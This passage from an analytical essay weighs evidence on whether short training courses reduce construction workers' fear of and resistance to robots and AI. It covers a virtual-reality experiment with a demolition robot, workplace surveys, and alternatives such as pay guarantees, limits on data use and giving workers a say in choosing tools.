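| Trust in the robot, in person | 2.88 | 3.40 | 0.52 |
| Confidence, virtual reality | 2.79 | 4.42 | 1.62 |
| Confidence, in person | 2.82 | 3.56 | 0.74 |

All the workers then drove the real robot. Partway through, the researchers paused the test to check how aware each worker was of hazards, such as a power cable lying too close to the robot's supporting legs. The virtual-reality group scored 98% and the other group 86%, so the virtual-reality group's extra trust had not made it careless.

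The experiment compared two courses but had no untrained group, so it can't show how much either achieved. The in-person trainees shared one robot and got less time at the controls. The headset group's extra practice may explain the difference better than the headset does, and Adami and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. A union training centre might do just as well with a real robot and smaller classes.

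It is also unclear whether the workers became less afraid for their jobs. Only three of the 21 statements in the trust score were about losing work or damage to a career. Eleven were about feeling familiar or comfortable with the robot, or about the worker's own skills, which two hours of practice should improve. The average would still have risen by 1.38 points if the workers' answers on jobs hadn't changed and the other 18 had risen by an average of 1.61.

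The workers filled in the second questionnaire straight after the course, before the driving test, so the virtual-reality group's trust was based only on a simulation. In the Norwegian trial of a gesture-controlled robot described earlier, participants' ratings fell by about a point once they had used the machine. Adami and colleagues suggest that more trust will lead workers to accept robots, but they didn't follow up with them on building sites months later.

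The Brokk is also fairly easy for workers to accept. Every robot needs an operator to control it, so the course prepared workers for a job that the robot creates. A drywall taper learning about a machine that may halve the number of tapers needed has more reason to worry.

### Knowledge, trust and use

The people who learn the most don't always gain the most trust. *Participants matter* (Adami, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 construction workers who took the virtual-reality course with 25 graduate students of construction engineering. The workers seem to be the same people as the earlier virtual-reality group, because their scores are almost identical. The students' knowledge scores rose from 17 to 87 out of 100 and the workers' from 10 to 70, but the workers' trust rose more, by 1.38 points compared with 1.06 for the students.

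The workers' trust rose more than the students' partly because it started lower. The workers gained 63% of the points available between their starting score and the top of the scale, and the students gained 62%. By this measure, trust rose about equally in the two groups, although they had learned different amounts. A couple of hours with the robot may be enough to raise trust, regardless of how much people remember afterwards. Brokk's manufacturer helped with the study.

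Studies of safety training give some idea of whether a change in attitude affects behaviour. *The efficacy of virtual-reality based safety training in construction*, a small study, found that trainees strongly believed the technology had improved their learning. But interviews the next day found no significant difference in how well they identified risks or how many risks they would take in a hypothetical situation. *Improvement of short term outcomes with VR based safety training* compared virtual reality with lectures on working at height, and followed 102 workers from six Colombian building sites for longer. Both groups later reported safer behaviour, but the workers weren't randomly assigned and may have overstated how safely they behaved.

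The most direct evidence that a short course can increase AI use comes from Google's AI training pilots in Britain. Google reports that use "rocketed" after a few hours' training and that participants were still using AI three months later, often daily. Google sells AI tools, so it has an interest in this result. The people helped most by the training were those who had been unlikely to use AI, especially older and less confident people. They may never have objected to AI, so the pilots are better evidence about unfamiliarity than about resistance.

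A tool's usability may affect workers' willingness to use it more than their trust in it does. Babamiri, Heidarimoghadam and colleagues (2022), in *Insights into the relationship between usability and willingness to use a robot*, surveyed 400 men who worked with welding and press robots at a car company. In their statistical model, a one-standard-deviation rise in a robot's usability went with a rise of 0.71 in willingness to use it, while the same rise in trust went with a rise of 0.14. Usability mattered more to workers who feared that technology would replace them. The exact numbers are unreliable, because the model fits the answers poorly and the men who found a robot usable nearly always trusted it too.

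More trust isn't always better. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) argues that workers' trust should match what a robot can do and should change as they watch it perform, whereas most construction research treats trust as fixed. By the paper's standard, a good course on using a chatbot might make an electrician more suspicious of its answers about the electrical code. A questionnaire that measured only trust would wrongly count that course as a failure.

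### Why trained workers may like AI more anyway

Workplace surveys cover far more people than the experiments, but they can't establish cause and effect. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that workers had better outcomes where employers trained and consulted them. The OECD surveyed over 5,000 workers in seven countries in early 2022, all in manufacturing and finance. *AI and work*, by the consultancy Capgemini, cites this research as finding that 90% of workers with AI training said AI had improved their performance, compared with 70% of those without training.

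Training might not have caused any of that 20-point gap. Suppose that 95% of people who are keen on AI say it improves their work, compared with 55% of people who are wary of it, and that training changes nobody's mind. If seven in eight trained workers and three in eight untrained workers are keen, 90% of the trained group and 70% of the untrained group will still say AI improves their work. The groups would have to be very different for their attitudes to explain the whole gap, so training probably had some effect. But keen workers are more likely to volunteer for courses, and firms that pay for training may also buy better software.

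Using AI may also lead people to want training. According to Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, people who use AI at work feel they need more training than people who don't. Between 16% and 40% of workers neither use AI nor think they need training in it, and these workers are more likely to be older and in manual jobs. Many of the tradespeople a voluntary course was meant to persuade would therefore probably not sign up.

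Employers also do not offer training to everyone equally. OECD's *Maximising the benefits of AI while ensuring the safety and trustworthiness*, which covers Japan, found that AI users in firms short of labour were less likely to have resources for learning to work with AI. If the same is true of building contractors, those short of labour may have the least time to train their workers, even though these workers have less reason than others to fear for their jobs.

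In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Nakavachara (2025) reanalysed the OECD's data and found that AI users were more likely to report improvements in their mental health, enjoyment of work and physical safety, but this is not evidence that training makes workers more willing to accept AI either. The effects ranged from 8.9% to 21.3% and were strongest for people born between 1981 and 1996. On the Chinese housing project described earlier, workers aged 30 to 49, roughly the same generation, were the least favourable to robots. A bank employee who uses software to write reports is in a very different position from a painter on piece rates who loses the best walls to a robot.

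### Able and anxious at the same time

The claim also assumes that workers who become more capable feel more secure. In *Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation*, Wu (2026) surveyed 530 employees in China. People whose workplaces used more AI felt better able to adapt and more in control of their work, but they were also more anxious about AI, and the anxious ones felt less secure in their jobs. The migrant factory workers described earlier showed the same mixture. Wu's survey can't show that AI caused these feelings, but it gives no reason to expect that greater ability will cancel out the fear.

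Workers also worry more about their jobs than their employers' plans would suggest. The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with over 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers. *The employment impact of AI* reports that workers' concerns about job security remain substantial, although most employers don't expect AI to reduce their headcount soon. Better information about employers' plans might reassure some of these workers, but it would do less for a carpenter, because a contractor who expects no job cuts may still not hire him for the next project.

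Fear may also fade without any course. Heinold, Funk and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on robots in industry in *OSH related risks and opportunities for industrial human-robot interaction* and reported that stress and fear of job loss tend to peak when the machines arrive and then subside. Trust tends to grow with exposure. Employers usually train people at about the time a machine arrives, so researchers who surveyed workers before the course and again six months later would credit the course with some improvement that would have happened anyway. They would also miss anyone who had left in the meantime.

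The evidence is weakest for the last step, from less insecurity to less resistance. Many workers on the Chinese housing project saw robots as competitors but did not view them negatively, and the Californian drywall finishers' union negotiated over a machine that its members feared.

Insecurity can reduce resistance to AI, because workers such as migrants on employer-tied visas risk more by objecting. If training made building workers more secure, some might feel freer to object. Employers who want less resistance could therefore rate a course poorly even if workers valued the security it gave them.

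### When a course removes none of the causes

Training helps with some objections to AI, such as the fear of breaking a machine or being blamed for an AI's mistake. It doesn't resolve objections to monitoring, because a roofer who learns how a location tag works is still tracked and better understands what his foreman can see.

Training doesn't change piece rates, so a painter who loses the easy walls to a robot earns less even if he understands the robot well. If a contractor needs fewer tapers, training all of them may change which ones he keeps, but not how many.

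An offer of training can also give workers reason to fear that their employer plans to automate. Suppose a taper thinks there is a 20% chance that his contractor will buy a finishing robot. Suppose also that 80% of contractors who plan to buy a robot offer a course first, and 5% of those who don't plan to buy one offer the same course. If his contractor offers the course, the taper should raise his estimate to 80%.

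Suppose too that he would have a 50% chance of losing his job to the robot without training and a 25% chance with it.

| | Chance of a robot | Chance of losing the job if it comes | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he hears of the course | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| After he has taken it | 80% | 25% | 20% |

The course halves the worker's risk if the robot comes, but he finishes it twice as worried as he was before he heard of it. His worry is justified, because he has learned something true about his contractor's plans from the course. If the contractor had already announced the robot, the same course would have cut his estimate of the risk from 50% to 25%. Contractors would therefore do better to announce a purchase, and say what will happen to the crew, before they offer training.

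### What workers at risk prefer

The political scientist Aina Gallego and colleagues ran a survey of workers in Spain, which included an experiment, to test whether people who feel threatened by technology ask for help in adapting to it. They found little sign that workers who worried about technology wanted more compensation for its effects. These workers were more inclined to want the government to slow the technology down.

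In three US survey experiments, Baobao Zhang told workers how automation was affecting jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Warning people about automation therefore doesn't seem to increase support for retraining.

Neither project focused on building workers, and people may answer differently about a national policy than about a machine on their own site. But it would make sense for many tradespeople to want technology slowed down. Most British site workers want to stay in their current occupation, and a taper in his late fifties who retrains as an electrician may never earn back the pay he loses.

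Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts responses to AI's effects on jobs into four groups: brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Governments and unions therefore have more options than retraining or doing nothing.

### Training compared with other responses

Each of the main alternatives answers an objection that training leaves alone.

| Response | Objection it answers | Evidence that it works |
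|---|---|---|
| Training | Not knowing how to use a tool, fear of mistakes | One randomised experiment in construction, on attitudes straight after the course |
| Guaranteed work or pay | Fewer jobs, lower piece-rate earnings | Interviews on one building project and a dock agreement from 1960 |
| A say in choosing tools | Poor tools, loss of control | Surveys and interviews that can't establish cause |
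| Limits on data use | Monitoring | One small study of farmworkers |
| A share of the gains | Firms profiting while workers lose pay | The same dock agreement |

A guarantee directly addresses the fear of losing income. Nearly half of the workers interviewed on the Chinese housing project demanded one. The West Coast dock agreement is better evidence than any questionnaire, because the dockworkers went on to work with the machines. But its guarantee never paid out, so nobody knows whether they would have stayed cooperative in a slump.

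Guaranteeing workers' pay costs a contractor far more than training them. Suppose six painters each earn $200 for an eight-hour day and would lose $80 a day on piece rates once a robot paints the easy walls. Making up their pay for a 20-day job would cost the contractor $9,600. A two-hour course for all six would cost $300 in wages, plus the instructor's fee. A contractor may prefer training simply because it is cheaper, even if lost pay is what the painters object to.

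Giving workers a say in choosing tools is a suitable response to complaints about control and quality. In *Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots* (2023), interviewees said that workers need control over a robot before they will trust it. Some thought managers should explain the benefits, involve workers in decisions, train them and let them give feedback that improves the machine. Heinold and colleagues also note that informing and involving employees can help acceptance. In construction, though, the main contractor may have chosen the system months before the drywall crew arrives. If someone records the crew's opinion, it could still affect the next purchase.

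Limits on data use would probably be the cheapest response to fears of monitoring. A promise not to collect location data reassured the farmworkers described earlier. A contractor could make a similar promise credible by deleting location records after each shift, or by agreeing in writing never to use them to judge anyone's speed, and by letting a union or an outside auditor check.

Giving workers a share of the gains works best when a tool saves a lot of money. In the earlier bricklaying example, the contractor's whole saving would have replaced less than half of the crew's lost pay. Self-employed workers who use chatbots need no agreement to share gains, and perhaps no persuading, because they keep the time they save.

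These measures can be combined, and a course may work better alongside them. A painter on an unprotected piece rate has a reason to learn to use the robot slowly, because its speed reduces his pay. Protecting his daily pay gives him a reason to learn it properly.

### Who gets called resistant

Some critics object to training workers out of their resistance. They argue that if a tool is bad or the terms are unfair, calling workers resistant blames them instead of the people who chose the tool or set the terms, and training becomes a way to correct the workers.

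A fair amount of evidence supports them, including the link between usability and willingness among the car workers. Training could not have given the Spanish bricklayers a way to stop the brick-handing robot themselves, and hardly any construction workers have a robot they could refuse to use.

Before booking a course, contractors can check whether training would help by asking their best operator to use the machine for a week on ordinary work. If the expert can't get good results with it, more training won't help the rest of the crew. If the expert gets good results but earns less, the pay rate is the problem. Training makes sense when the expert gets good results without earning less and the others can't yet keep up.

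Under the critics' argument, workers can still object to a tool that works well. American painters struck in the 1950s against the paint roller, which threatened their hours because it was a good tool. They hardly needed training to use it, and training would not have changed their minds.
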